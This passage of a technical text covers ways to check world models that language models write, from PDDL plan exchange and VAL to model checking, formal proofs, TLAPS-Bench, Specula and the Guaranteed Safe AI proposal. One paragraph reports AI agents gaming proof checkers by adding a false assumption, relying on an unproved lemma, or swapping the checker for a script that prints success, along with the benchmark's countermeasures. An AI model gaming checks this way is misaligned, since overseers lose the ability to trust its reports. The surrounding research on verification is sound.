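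POMDP Coder needs access to the hidden states after each run. This was easy with the robot, because finding the apple revealed the only thing hidden. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, remove that requirement. Their system, Pinductor, uses the program to simulate many possible hidden states, gives more weight to those whose predicted observations are close to the recorded one, and scores the program by how close the weighted predictions are. It performed about as well as a method that was given the hidden states.

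Unlike the closed-deck test, this score gives partial credit for near misses, but it can miss similar errors. It takes the average after reducing the weight of states that contradict the recorded observation. If a four-sided die shows a three, a program with a six-sided die is barely penalized for simulating fives and sixes, because those rolls hardly count in the average. The average weight before this adjustment would be a better measure of such errors, since about a quarter of the simulated rolls match with the correct die and only a sixth with the wrong one.

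## Planning domains written in PDDL

Language models can describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) instead of Python. PDDL is a standard notation for actions, the conditions they require and the changes they make. It dates from 1998, so its planners and checking tools are mature.

### One action in Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks around a table. A state is the set of facts that are true, such as `(on c a)`, which means that block c sits on block a. This action picks up a block from the table:

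```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x))))
```

Here `?x` can be any block, and a block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it. The action is legal if all three preconditions are in the current state. Applying it deletes the facts marked `not` and adds `(holding ?x)`. Blocksworld has three other actions. `put-down` places the held block on the table, `stack` places it on a clear block, and `unstack` uses an empty hand to lift a clear block off another.

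The actions belong in the domain file, which also declares the types of object and the predicates (kinds of fact). The problem file describes one task in that domain:

```
(define (problem move-a-onto-b)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects a b c - block)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (on a b)))
```

Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) explain in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* that any fact missing from the initial state is false. The goal lists only what must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of legal actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

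### Advantages and limits

Actions in basic PDDL can only require, add and delete facts. A planner can read these conditions and effects directly and use them to estimate how far a state is from the goal. With a Python model, MCTS has to run the code to find out what an action does.

PDDL also has ready-made plan validators. The most common is VAL, which takes a domain, a problem and a plan, and works through the plan one action at a time. It reports an error if an action's preconditions don't hold or if the final state doesn't meet the goal.

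PDDL's main drawback is that it can express less than Python. The basic language covers only tasks with no opponent, chance or hidden information, which rules out the card games of the previous section. An extension, PDDL 2.1, adds numbers and durations.

### Seven checks

These checks run roughly from weakest to strongest. The last three need a reference, usually files that an expert has written by hand.

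1. The files parse.
2. They fit together, meaning that the problem file uses only declared objects and predicates, with the right number and types of arguments.
3. A planner finds a plan.
4. VAL accepts the plan.
5. Plans from the generated domain work in the reference domain, and plans from the reference domain work in the generated one.
6. Random action sequences have the same outcomes in both domains.
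7. The files are equivalent to the reference files up to renaming.

The second check compares names without checking what they mean. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a domain with two predicates, `tile-clear` and `tile-free`, that mean the same thing. If one action adds `tile-free` and another requires `tile-clear`, the files pass this check, but the first action never enables the second.

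### A missing condition

Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld domain correctly except that `pick-up` lacks the precondition `(handempty)`. The files still parse and fit together. For the problem above, a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns three steps:

1. `unstack c a`. The hand now holds c.
2. `pick-up a`. The hand now holds both c and a.
3. `stack a b`. Block a is on b, so the goal holds.

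VAL accepts this plan because every step meets the preconditions in the generated domain. VAL checks a plan only against the domain it is given, so passing the check doesn't show that the domain matches the real task.

Running the same plan in the reference domain exposes the error. VAL rejects step 2 because the hand isn't empty. The shortest correct plan has four steps, with `put-down c` after the first.

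Testing in the other direction reveals no error, because every plan from the reference domain, including the four-step plan, also works in the generated domain. The effects are identical, so each plan passes through the same states, and removing a precondition can't make a legal step illegal.

### An extra condition

Suppose `pick-up` is correct but `stack` has an extra precondition, `(ontable ?y)`, so a block can go only onto a block that is on the table. In a new problem, b is on c, a is on the table, and the goal is again to have a on b.

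In the reference domain, the plan has two steps, `pick-up a` and `stack a b`. In the generated domain, the planner must first move b to the table, so the plan has four steps. VAL accepts the four-step plan in both domains. Any plan that is valid in the stricter generated domain is also valid in the reference domain, so checking generated-domain plans against the reference domain can never reveal an extra precondition. The extra precondition shows up only when VAL checks the two-step reference plan in the generated domain, where `stack a b` fails.

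| Check | `pick-up` without `(handempty)` | `stack` with `(ontable ?y)` |
|---|---|---|
| Files parse and fit together | Pass | Pass |
| Planner finds a plan | Pass | Pass |
| VAL accepts it in the generated domain | Pass | Pass |
| Generated plan works in the reference domain | **Fail** | Pass |
| Reference plan works in the generated domain | Pass | **Fail** |

These results depend on the test problems. If the goal were a new tower of three blocks, the extra condition would leave the planner without a plan. If a and b both start clear on the table, the shortest plan for putting a on b is the same with or without `(handempty)`, so exchanging that one plan would not reveal that the condition is missing.

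### Plan exchange in practice

*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested plan exchange on 30 drone domains, such as delivery and watering, with nine problems each. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-Chat wrote the domains from descriptions that could leave out some conditions and effects. The researchers fixed any syntax errors that remained after several attempts. With the best prompt, a planner solved 95.2% of the 270 problems.

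Reference plans worked in the generated domains consistently more often than generated plans worked in the reference domains. This suggests that the generated domains were more often too permissive than too strict. But part of the difference may come from the planner, which looks for short plans and so tends to find any shortcut that a missing condition allows. A reference plan reveals an extra condition only if it happens to violate it.

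Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, average the two directions into one score:

score = ½ × (share of reference plans that work in the generated domain + share of generated plans that work in the reference domain)

With one plan in each direction, both Blocksworld errors above score 0.5, although they need opposite repairs. Testers should therefore report the share for each direction separately. They should also describe the directions in words, because "forward" means opposite directions in SPAR and in the paper by Oswald and colleagues. Oswald and colleagues use up to 100 plans per problem, which makes them less likely to miss an error.

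They also compared two kinds of feedback for repairing a domain. Plan feedback runs reference plans in the generated domain and reports where they fail, so it can't reveal a missing precondition, but landmark feedback can. A landmark here is a set of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. In the first Blocksworld problem, every correct plan contains `put-down c` or `stack c b`, because the hand has to release c before it can take a. The faulty three-step plan contains neither action.

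Each method had 20 runs on each of eight domains. With GPT-5 mini, the average score was 54% without feedback, 64% with plan feedback and 71% with landmark feedback. Out of 160 runs per method, 17 had perfect scores without feedback, 31 with plan feedback and 35 with landmark feedback. Combining the two kinds of feedback and searching over the possible repairs also gave an average of 71%.

### Random action sequences

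Random sequences can test actions that no plan happens to use. Mahdavi and colleagues introduced such a measure, the exploration walk score, in 2024 as part of their work on repairing PDDL through interaction with an environment. Let A be the share of random sequences from the reference that are also legal in the generated domain, averaged over lengths from one step up to a maximum. B is the same share in the other direction. The score is their harmonic mean:

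score = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

For the domain without `(handempty)`, A is 1. To find B for up to two steps in the first problem, suppose each action is chosen at random from those the faulty domain allows. The first action is either `pick-up b` or `unstack c a`, and both are legal in the reference. After `pick-up b`, the two domains allow the same actions. After `unstack c a`, the faulty domain allows five actions, two of which are illegal in the reference because they pick up a second block. A two-step sequence is therefore legal in the reference with probability ½ + ½ × 3/5 = 0.8. Averaging this with the one-step probability of 1 gives B = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and a score of about 0.95. The score is this high even though the shortest plan the faulty domain allows for this problem is illegal in the reference.

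The score also checks only whether actions are legal. If a drone's `take-photo` action fails to record that it took the photo, and no other action depends on that fact, every random sequence still matches. A planner would expose the mistake because it could not reach a goal that requires a photo.

*Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes PDDL from pictures of grid puzzles such as Sokoban. It uses two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. GPT-4o writes the PDDL files. A smaller model, trained on 430,000 simulated action sequences, describes the picture and predicts what actions will do. The system first regenerates files that don't parse or fit together. It then checks whether the PDDL files and the smaller model's predictions agree on random action sequences, and sends any mismatches to GPT-4o.

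The researchers generated files from one puzzle and tested them on 100 new ones, repeating this 15 times for each of six games. The planner found correct plans for 70.0% of the new puzzles, compared with 30.7% when GPT-4o never revised its files. The figure was 61.1% without the mismatch reports and 47.5% without the initial screening.

The reference in this test is a model that predicted action outcomes correctly in 85.5% of test cases overall and 75.2% in Sokoban, so some mismatches with the PDDL file are the model's errors. When the researchers added a new rule that a frozen player loses the next action, the model explained the rule correctly 71.1% of the time but never applied it. A correct PDDL file would not match those predictions, and changing the file to match them might break it.

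### Equivalence up to renaming

Two PDDL files can describe the same task even when their text differs. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an exact test of equivalence for problem files that share a domain. The test turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal does, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the graphs identical.

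The added facts matter because goals can leave facts out. With only two blocks, the goal `(on a b)` implies that b is on the table, a is clear and the hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts has the same goal as one that lists only `(on a b)`. With a third block, the goals differ, because b could be on c.

Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Many files used object types that are missing from the given domain but appear in other published versions of it. Zuo and colleagues also point out that a valid file may have nothing to do with the user's request. For example, if a file's goal already holds at the start, an empty plan solves it.

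Domain files are harder to compare because the actions can differ too. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) defines two domains as functionally equivalent if they can solve the same problems for any set of objects, even with different plans. Its tool first removes redundant actions, such as one that combines `pick-up` and `stack` in a single step. It then looks for a mapping between the predicates that makes the remaining actions match. The tool took less than 43 seconds for each domain tested. If a domain has several actions with the same effects, the tool may be unable to determine whether the domains are equivalent. It also can't handle domains that describe the same facts with different numbers of predicates.

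### Accepted files and matching files

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports how often files that pass the checks available in real use also match a reference. A language model received a correct domain file, a problem description and up to three attempts to write the problem file. The system accepted a file if it passed the first four checks and a critic, a language model that compared it with the description. The researchers then compared the final files with the reference, ignoring object names. For the Planetarium problems, they also tested equivalence.

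The table shows the results without example files in the prompt. Each row covers about 60 problems.

| Problems | Model | Accepted | Matched | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 81.4% | 93.2% |
| Planetarium | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Depot, logistics, satellite | GPT-4.1 mini | 41.7% | 56.7% | – |
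| Depot, logistics, satellite | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 66.7% | – |
| Depot, logistics, satellite | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 61.0% | – |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 0% | – |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 6.7% | – |
| PDDL 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 25.0% | – |

The gap between accepted and matched files overstates the number of wrong files. All of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files were equivalent to the reference, including the 23% that didn't match it. For GPT-4.1 mini, however, at least 23% of all Planetarium problems ended with an accepted file that wasn't equivalent.

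The large gap in PDDL 2.1 is harder to interpret because no equivalence test was available. Some mismatches were real errors, such as leaving out the quantity the plan should minimize. A planner can still solve such a file, but it may return a wasteful plan.

In every setting, VAL accepted plans for the same share of problems as the planner solved, so it added nothing to the planner's own result here. One would expect this when a reliable planner and VAL use the same files.

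The critic sometimes made results worse. In the depot, logistics and satellite domains, 18% of the files GPT-4.1 mini wrote matched the reference but were rejected. The critic probably caused most of these rejections, since a file that matches the reference should parse and have a plan. Repairs also lowered the share of matching files from 66.7% to 56.7%. The researchers checked 24 of the critic's decisions by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 acceptances and eight of the 12 rejections were wrong.

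The study assumes that the domain file is correct, so it doesn't measure errors like the missing `(handempty)`.

### Without a reference domain

A new task usually has no reference domain, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Checks of parsing, fit and planning can still catch some errors. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added a review of the plan in *UniDomain*, where they generated small domains from 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. For each domain, a language model wrote five test problems from the predicates alone, so that it couldn't tailor the problems to faulty actions. A planner had to solve at least three. Another language model then read the plan for the hardest problem and looked for steps that make no physical sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

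Checking solvability can't reveal a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Reviewing the plan might, since a reader could notice that the hand picks up object a while holding object c. Solvability also shows little about whether a domain covers the tasks that matter. A planner succeeded on 19% of 100 new tasks when it used the most relevant small domain for each, even though those domains had perfect scores for syntax and solvability. It succeeded on 85% with a domain merged from 40 small ones.

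Other checks need only knowledge of the task:

- **Look for actions that delete a fact they don't require.** The faulty `pick-up` deletes `(handempty)` without requiring it. Shrinah and colleagues' definition of an action rules this out. Some valid PDDL domains do it on purpose, so treat it as a warning.
- **Test invariants from the written rules on random action sequences.** In the faulty domain, the rule that the hand never holds two blocks can fail after two steps.
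- **Write some plans that should work and some that should fail, and run them all through VAL.** Plans that should work can expose extra conditions, and plans that should fail can expose missing ones. If a language model repairs the domain, accept the result only if it passes every test. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets the same requirement, because a repair can closely resemble the correct one and still fail a test.
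- **Ask someone who knows the task to state landmarks.** "Block c must go somewhere before the hand can take a" is easy to say without knowing PDDL, and a computer can check whether each generated plan includes a suitable action.

If it is safe to act in the real task, testers can also check the domain by carrying out the generated plans there. A failed step points to a missing precondition or a wrong effect. These trials don't reveal extra preconditions, because the planner never proposes actions that violate them. Testers therefore also need to try some actions that the domain doesn't allow.

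## Exhaustive checking and formal proof

Tests check only a sample of a task's reachable states, so they can miss errors in the rest. If there are few enough states, a computer can check them all. For larger tasks, a proof can cover every state through reasoning about the code instead of running it.

### Comparing every reachable state

Aguilar Martín compared all 5,478 reachable states of tic-tac-toe by breadth-first search, which visits all states one move from the start, then all states two moves away, and so on. In this version, `ref` is the reference implementation and `gen` is the generated program:

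```python
from collections import deque

def view(game, state):                       # what a planner can learn here
    if game.is_terminal(state):
        return "over", game.returns(state)
    return state["current_player"], sorted(game.legal_actions(state))

def compare(ref, gen):
    first = (ref.initial_state(), gen.initial_state())
    seen, queue = {repr(first)}, deque([(first, [])])
    while queue:
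        (r, g), moves = queue.popleft()
        if view(ref, r) != view(gen, g):
            return moves                     # these moves expose a difference
        if not ref.is_terminal(r):
            for a in ref.legal_actions(r):
                pair = (ref.apply_action(r, a), gen.apply_action(g, a))
                if repr(pair) not in seen:
                    seen.add(repr(pair))
                    queue.append((pair, moves + [a]))
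    return None                              # no difference anywhere
```

For the program that lacks the diagonal (2,4,6), `compare` returns `[2, 0, 4, 1, 6]`. Player 0 completes the diagonal on the fifth move, and the program lets play continue.

The code pairs each state of one program with the state that the other reaches by the same moves, and checks whether a planner would see a difference. It never compares boards, so the programs can store them in completely different ways. If the code finds no difference, the pairs form a bisimulation, which is a matching between the states of two models in which the starting states match, matched states look the same from outside, and the same action always leads from matched states to matched states. For deterministic programs, this means every sequence of actions looks the same from outside in both. In games with chance, each outcome must also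 have the same probability in both matched states, and in games with hidden information `view` must include what each player observes.

How a program stores states affects how much computation the comparison takes. If the tic-tac-toe program also kept a list of the moves played, the search would visit 549,946 pairs instead of 5,478, because players can reach the same board by playing moves in many different orders.

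### When there are too many states

Aguilar Martín counted more than 3 million reachable states for Trike on a board with six cells per side, and expected far more for the five-by-five chess game. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion, which would take 52 days to check at a million states per second. A tester may not know in advance whether a search will finish, since *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, describes finding the exact number of states as surprisingly hard.

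Symmetry can reduce the work. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 different positions if rotations and reflections of a board count as one. But checking one board from each group assumes that the program treats every board in the group alike, and it may not. If the search keeps a board with the diagonal (0,4,8) and skips its mirror image, it won't detect that (2,4,6) is missing from `LINES`. The tester therefore has to check the program's symmetry first. This is easy in tic-tac-toe because only `LINES` treats some squares differently from others, so the tester just has to check that every rotation and reflection of `LINES` produces the same set of lines.

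Another option is to check every state up to a certain depth. The first eight moves of Connect Four lead to only about 260,000 positions. But the `range(5)` error described earlier affects only wins in the top row. Such a win needs four full columns, so it can't happen before move 24, and a search that stops at move 20 will miss the error.

A tester can reach rules that apply only late in a game by starting the search from late positions. For the chess tiebreak, the search could start at move 97 of several recorded games and try every continuation to move 100. It would still miss reachable states that don't follow from those starting positions.

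### Model checking

Model checking doesn't require a reference implementation. The tester supplies a model with finitely many states and the properties it should have, and a computer checks those properties in every reachable state. If a property fails, the model checker returns a sequence of actions that leads to the failure.

*An Efficient Solution for Model Checking Abstract State Machine Using Bogor* (2014) applies this method to a tic-tac-toe simulator, checking among other properties that the two players never both win. The model checker visited 49,304 states and found no errors. The number of states is almost exactly nine times 5,478, the number of reachable tic-tac-toe positions, probably because the model also stores which of the nine squares the user has chosen.

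The program without the diagonal (2,4,6) would pass that check too. It stops the game at the first win it detects, so it never detects wins for both players. Model checking makes the search complete, but someone still has to choose properties that rule out incorrect programs.

Bounded model checking turns the code into a logical formula and uses a solver to find out whether any input can break a property. It covers all values of an input, but only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *HarnessLLM* that a low limit can miss bugs and a high one can exhaust the computer's memory. They had a language model write the setup code for checking nine libraries in the programming language Rust, and found six memory-safety bugs. The setup code came from existing tests but left out the assertions about correct results, because the researchers were looking only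 for crashes and memory errors. Such a check would not detect wrong rules in a game program.

### One small proof

Consider the claim that every action listed as legal leads to a valid state. For the tic-tac-toe program shown at the start, let x be the number of squares that player 0 holds, o the number that player 1 holds, and p the player to move. A state is valid if it has nine squares, each empty or held by one of the players, and

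x − o = p

In any valid state, `legal_actions` lists only empty squares, so calling `apply_action` with any of those actions puts p's mark in an empty square, leaves the other squares unchanged, and passes the turn.

- If p = 0, then x rises by 1, so x − o goes from 0 to 1. The next player is 1.
- If p = 1, then o rises by 1, so x − o goes from 1 to 0. The next player is 0.

The new state is valid in both cases. The empty starting board is valid too, so by induction every reachable state is valid. The proof would fail if `legal_actions` also listed occupied squares, because player 0 could replace one of player 1's marks and change x − o by 2.

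The proof depends on including whose turn it is in the property. Without the turn, the property is only that player 0 has as many marks as player 1 or one more. This is true in every reachable state, but the same argument doesn't prove it, because the argument has to cover every state with the property, including unreachable ones. For example, a board with one mark for player 0, none for player 1, and player 0 to move is unreachable but has the property, and the next move breaks it. Including the turn excludes such boards. A property that holds at the start and that every legal step preserves is called an inductive invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof.

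*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Raft, a protocol in which a group of servers elects a leader. An AI agent had to prove that no two servers lead in the same term. It did so by adding the facts that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server can't have voted for two leaders in the same term.

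In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the tic-tac-toe claim looks like this:

```dafny
datatype State = State(board: seq<int>, player: int)   // -1 marks an empty square

ghost predicate Valid(s: State) {
  |s.board| == 9 && (s.player == 0 || s.player == 1)
  && (forall m :: m in s.board ==> m in {-1, 0, 1})
  && multiset(s.board)[0] - multiset(s.board)[1] == s.player
}

lemma LegalMoveKeepsStateValid(s: State, a: int)
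  requires Valid(s) && a in LegalActions(s)
  ensures Valid(ApplyAction(s, a))
```

Dafny passes the claim to an automatic solver, which may need hints. Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean and Coq, a person or language model writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each step. The table compares these methods with the earlier ones.

| Method | What someone must supply | What a pass shows | What it assumes |
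|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing every state | A reference implementation | No sequence of legal actions can tell the programs apart | The reference is right |
| Model checking | A finite model and properties | The properties hold in every reachable state of the model | The properties say enough, and the model represents the full task |
| Bounded model checking | Code, properties and a limit | No property fails within the limit | Nothing goes wrong beyond it |
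| Dafny, Verus | Code and the conditions it must meet | The code meets the conditions for all permitted inputs | The conditions, the solver and the compiler are right |
| Lean, Coq | Definitions, a statement and its proof | The statement follows from the definitions | The definitions match the program that runs, and the kernel is right |

Most code world models are in Python, so a proof about a Dafny version applies to the Python version only if the two behave the same way. A simple solution is to have the language model write the program in Dafny, which can compile it to Python for the planner.

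The small proof above also works for the program without the diagonal (2,4,6), because it doesn't depend on which lines win. Another condition has to cover the winning lines. With rows and columns numbered from 0 to 2, it could require that `winner` returns `None` only if no player holds three squares that share a row, share a column, all have row = column, or all have row + column = 2. A verifier would reject the faulty program, because it can return `None` when a player holds the missing diagonal, where row + column = 2.

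A verified plan validator has its own machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan only if the plan is valid in the given PDDL domain. Like VAL, it would still accept the faulty three-step Blocksworld plan.

### How well language models write proofs

In 2024, language models needed a lot of help with short proofs. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to write verified programs in Dafny and Coq. The verifier checked the partial program after each addition, and the search dropped any branch where it found an error, because no later text could repair the error. The test set had 15 problems, such as defining a function that reverses a list and proving that reversing twice restores the original. With a model of 34 billion parameters and a limit of 5,000 tokens, tree search raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points over repeatedly writing whole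 programs. In Coq, writing whole programs never succeeded within that limit.

Two years later, a general coding agent proved thousands of much harder statements. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and up to 30 attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the error and the part still left to prove. It proved every lemma in all four sets:

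| Lemmas | Prover | Number proved |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs | Coq | 4,257 |
| Safety of Rust's standard libraries | Coq | 217 |
| Theory of regular languages | Coq | 318 |
| Parts of Iris not yet moved to Lean | Lean | 72 |

Earlier systems for Coq proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own tests, and about one in eight in the regular-language set. The new results measure how well an agent can prove statements that experts have already written and arranged in a useful order. The three Coq sets are also existing libraries with human proofs, and the model may have seen some of these proofs in training.

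Agents succeed less often when they have to find the intermediate steps themselves. TLAPS-Bench has 265 properties to prove about real systems, such as databases and consensus protocols. The systems are described in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state can change. Given a description and a property, an agent has to find the inductive invariant and divide up the proof. The best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70. Cheng and colleagues remove properties from the benchmark once they no longer challenge the best models, so this rate understates what agents can do on typical systems. They also used agents to prove 14 properties of three database logs that had no earlier proofs.

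Neither study covers game programs. The tic-tac-toe claim above is much simpler than a typical Iris lemma, so current agents could probably prove similar invariants for most board games. Proving that a program follows a whole rulebook would be a much larger task.

Agents also try to get around proof checkers. In TLAPS-Bench, one agent added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on an unproved helper lemma, and a third replaced the checker with a script that printed a success message. In response, the benchmark made the original statements read-only, required proofs of all helper lemmas, and repeated the final check on a clean machine. Anyone who accepts proofs from an agent needs similar precautions and should confirm that the proved statement is the one they asked for.

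### Combining traces with invariants

Language models can also write TLA+ descriptions of existing software. A tester can check these against recordings and general rules, as with a code world model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a description has correct syntax, runs without errors, allows the steps recorded from the real software, and satisfies the required invariants. In 2025, language models did well on a spinlock, a simple tool that lets one thread at a time use a resource, but poorly on large systems such as Raft.

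*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains why the recordings alone are not enough. If a recorded step is impossible in the description, an agent can make it possible by removing a condition. For example, a description that lets servers vote for any candidate will match every recorded election, but it will also allow votes that the real software forbids. PDDL has the same weakness, since plans from the reference domain can't reveal a missing precondition.

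In one case, a server's description didn't match a recording, so the agent changed the description to let the server overwrite the end of its log whenever new entries arrived. Every recording then matched, but a delayed message could delete an entry that the group had already agreed on. A model checker found the problem because the change broke the rule that servers never disagree about such entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict with the new ones.

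The invariants can also be wrong. Standard Raft reports an entry as committed only after a majority of servers have saved it to disk. The database MongoDB can be set to do so earlier to save time. An agent that used the textbook rule would flag this deliberate choice as a bug. When an invariant fails, the fault may therefore lie in the description, the software or the invariant. Specula tries to find out which by reproducing the failure in the real software.

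Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them. Model checking found 200 of the bugs, 187 by breadth-first search and 13 by long random runs. For the 187, the shortest sequence leading to each bug had a median length of nine steps. Breadth-first search can't find deeper bugs in the time available, so this median doesn't show that most bugs are shallow. To reach further, Specula builds a smaller model for each scenario by switching off irrelevant actions and merging several steps into one.

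Clear instructions seem to matter more than the choice of language. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) checks descriptions written in JavaScript and TLA+ against recordings of running systems. The contract, which sets out what a description must provide, affected accuracy more than the language did.

The same combination works for game programs. After each repair, a tester can replay all recorded games and check the invariants in every state up to a fixed depth. Replaying the games catches repairs that forbid too much, and checking the invariants catches some that allow too much.

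### Does a proof only move the problem?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is correct. If the rules given for the chess game omit the tiebreak, a program proved to follow them will omit it too.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals for proving AI systems safe because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, the library used in the earlier Connect Four test, describes four levels: properties, specification, implementation and reality. Each gap between levels is a separate difficulty, and a proof about code can't establish what happens in reality.

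The objection is stronger when a language model writes both the program and the specification. If the model misreads a rule, both may contain the same mistake, and a proof would show only that the program matches the specification. The studies of correlated errors suggest that such shared mistakes would be common when rules are unclear.

The usual reply is that a short statement is easier to check than a long program. In the Connect Four program, an error in one of many numbers removed four winning lines. A specification could define a win as four of a player's discs in a row, starting from any square in any of four directions, with all four squares on the board. Someone who knows the game can check that definition quickly. A person could still give the board five rows by mistake, but that error would be easy to notice because it would affect the whole game.

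This reply works better for some tasks than for others. Many wrong programs can satisfy short properties, such as a fixed number of cards. A complete specification of gin rummy would have to cover every scoring rule and might be almost as long as the program, so reviewing it would save little work. Proof helps most when the program is long for reasons unrelated to the rules. For example, a planner may need a very fast version of Connect Four that is hard to read. A proof that it behaves like a slow, simple version lets people check only the simple one.

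### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs to control powerful AI systems. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

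*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a model of the system's environment as a standard input to formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues later proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the open world. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which people could then inspect. They expect accurate prediction to be one of the main challenges. The verifier can check a system's outputs instead of the system itself, which avoids proofs about billions of neural-network parameters.

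The main objection is again that a proof applies to a model, which may differ from reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee properties of its software, but not that the landing would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a related proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, because this would need knowledge of biology that nobody has.

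Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 90%. But the formula helps only if someone can justify the value of ε in the situations the system will reach.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. For example, a tic-tac-toe model can let the opponent choose any empty square. A search through all replies can then prove that a strategy never loses, without predicting the opponent's choices. Extra moves for the opponent only make the proof harder, but extra moves for the system are dangerous because the strategy might depend on one that the real game forbids.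 If the model allows too many outcomes, no useful strategy will pass. This approach therefore suits limits such as a maximum temperature better than goals that require precise prediction.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But people might not be able to inspect those models, because the system's knowledge might exist only inside a neural network. The researchers themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behavior. They reply more convincingly that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a written model at least shows what they are.

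The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees, but it has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will soon agree to deploy powerful AI only behind such verified checks.

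The program now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it canceled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, though the first-phase projects continue. It then invited proposals until July 2026 to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems possible and test them with attacks. An earlier US military research program provides good evidence that proofs help in this area, since its verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

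ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly and cyberattacks were an urgent problem. It did not cite the critics' arguments. But the new focus is on software, where even the critics accept that proofs can work, so the program will provide less evidence about whether anyone can build a reliable world model of a complex physical setting. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the program also funds tools that help people find mistakes in them.

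## Checking the program while it is in use

Every real action can also test the program. Before acting, the agent uses the program to predict what it will observe next. Afterward, it compares the prediction with what it actually observes. If the two differ, the remaining steps were planned for a situation that doesn't exist, so the agent drops them. For a task with one agent and no chance events, the check is a short loop:

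```python
def run_plan(task, state, plan, log):
    for i, action in enumerate(plan):
        predicted = apply_action(state, action)
        seen = task.step(action)                 # the real action
        if observation(predicted) != seen:
            log.append((state, action, observation(predicted), seen))
            return plan[i + 1:]                  # steps not carried out
        state = predicted
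    return []
```

No program can predict a die roll or an opponent's choice, so the agent checks that the program allows the actual outcome, then applies that outcome and plans again.

The check needs no reference implementation, but it can't reveal that `legal_actions` leaves out a good move, because the planner never plays that move. Some mismatches also appear too late to help. A chess program that lacks the piece-count tiebreak predicts everything correctly until move 100, when the game is over.

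### One mismatch in time and one too late

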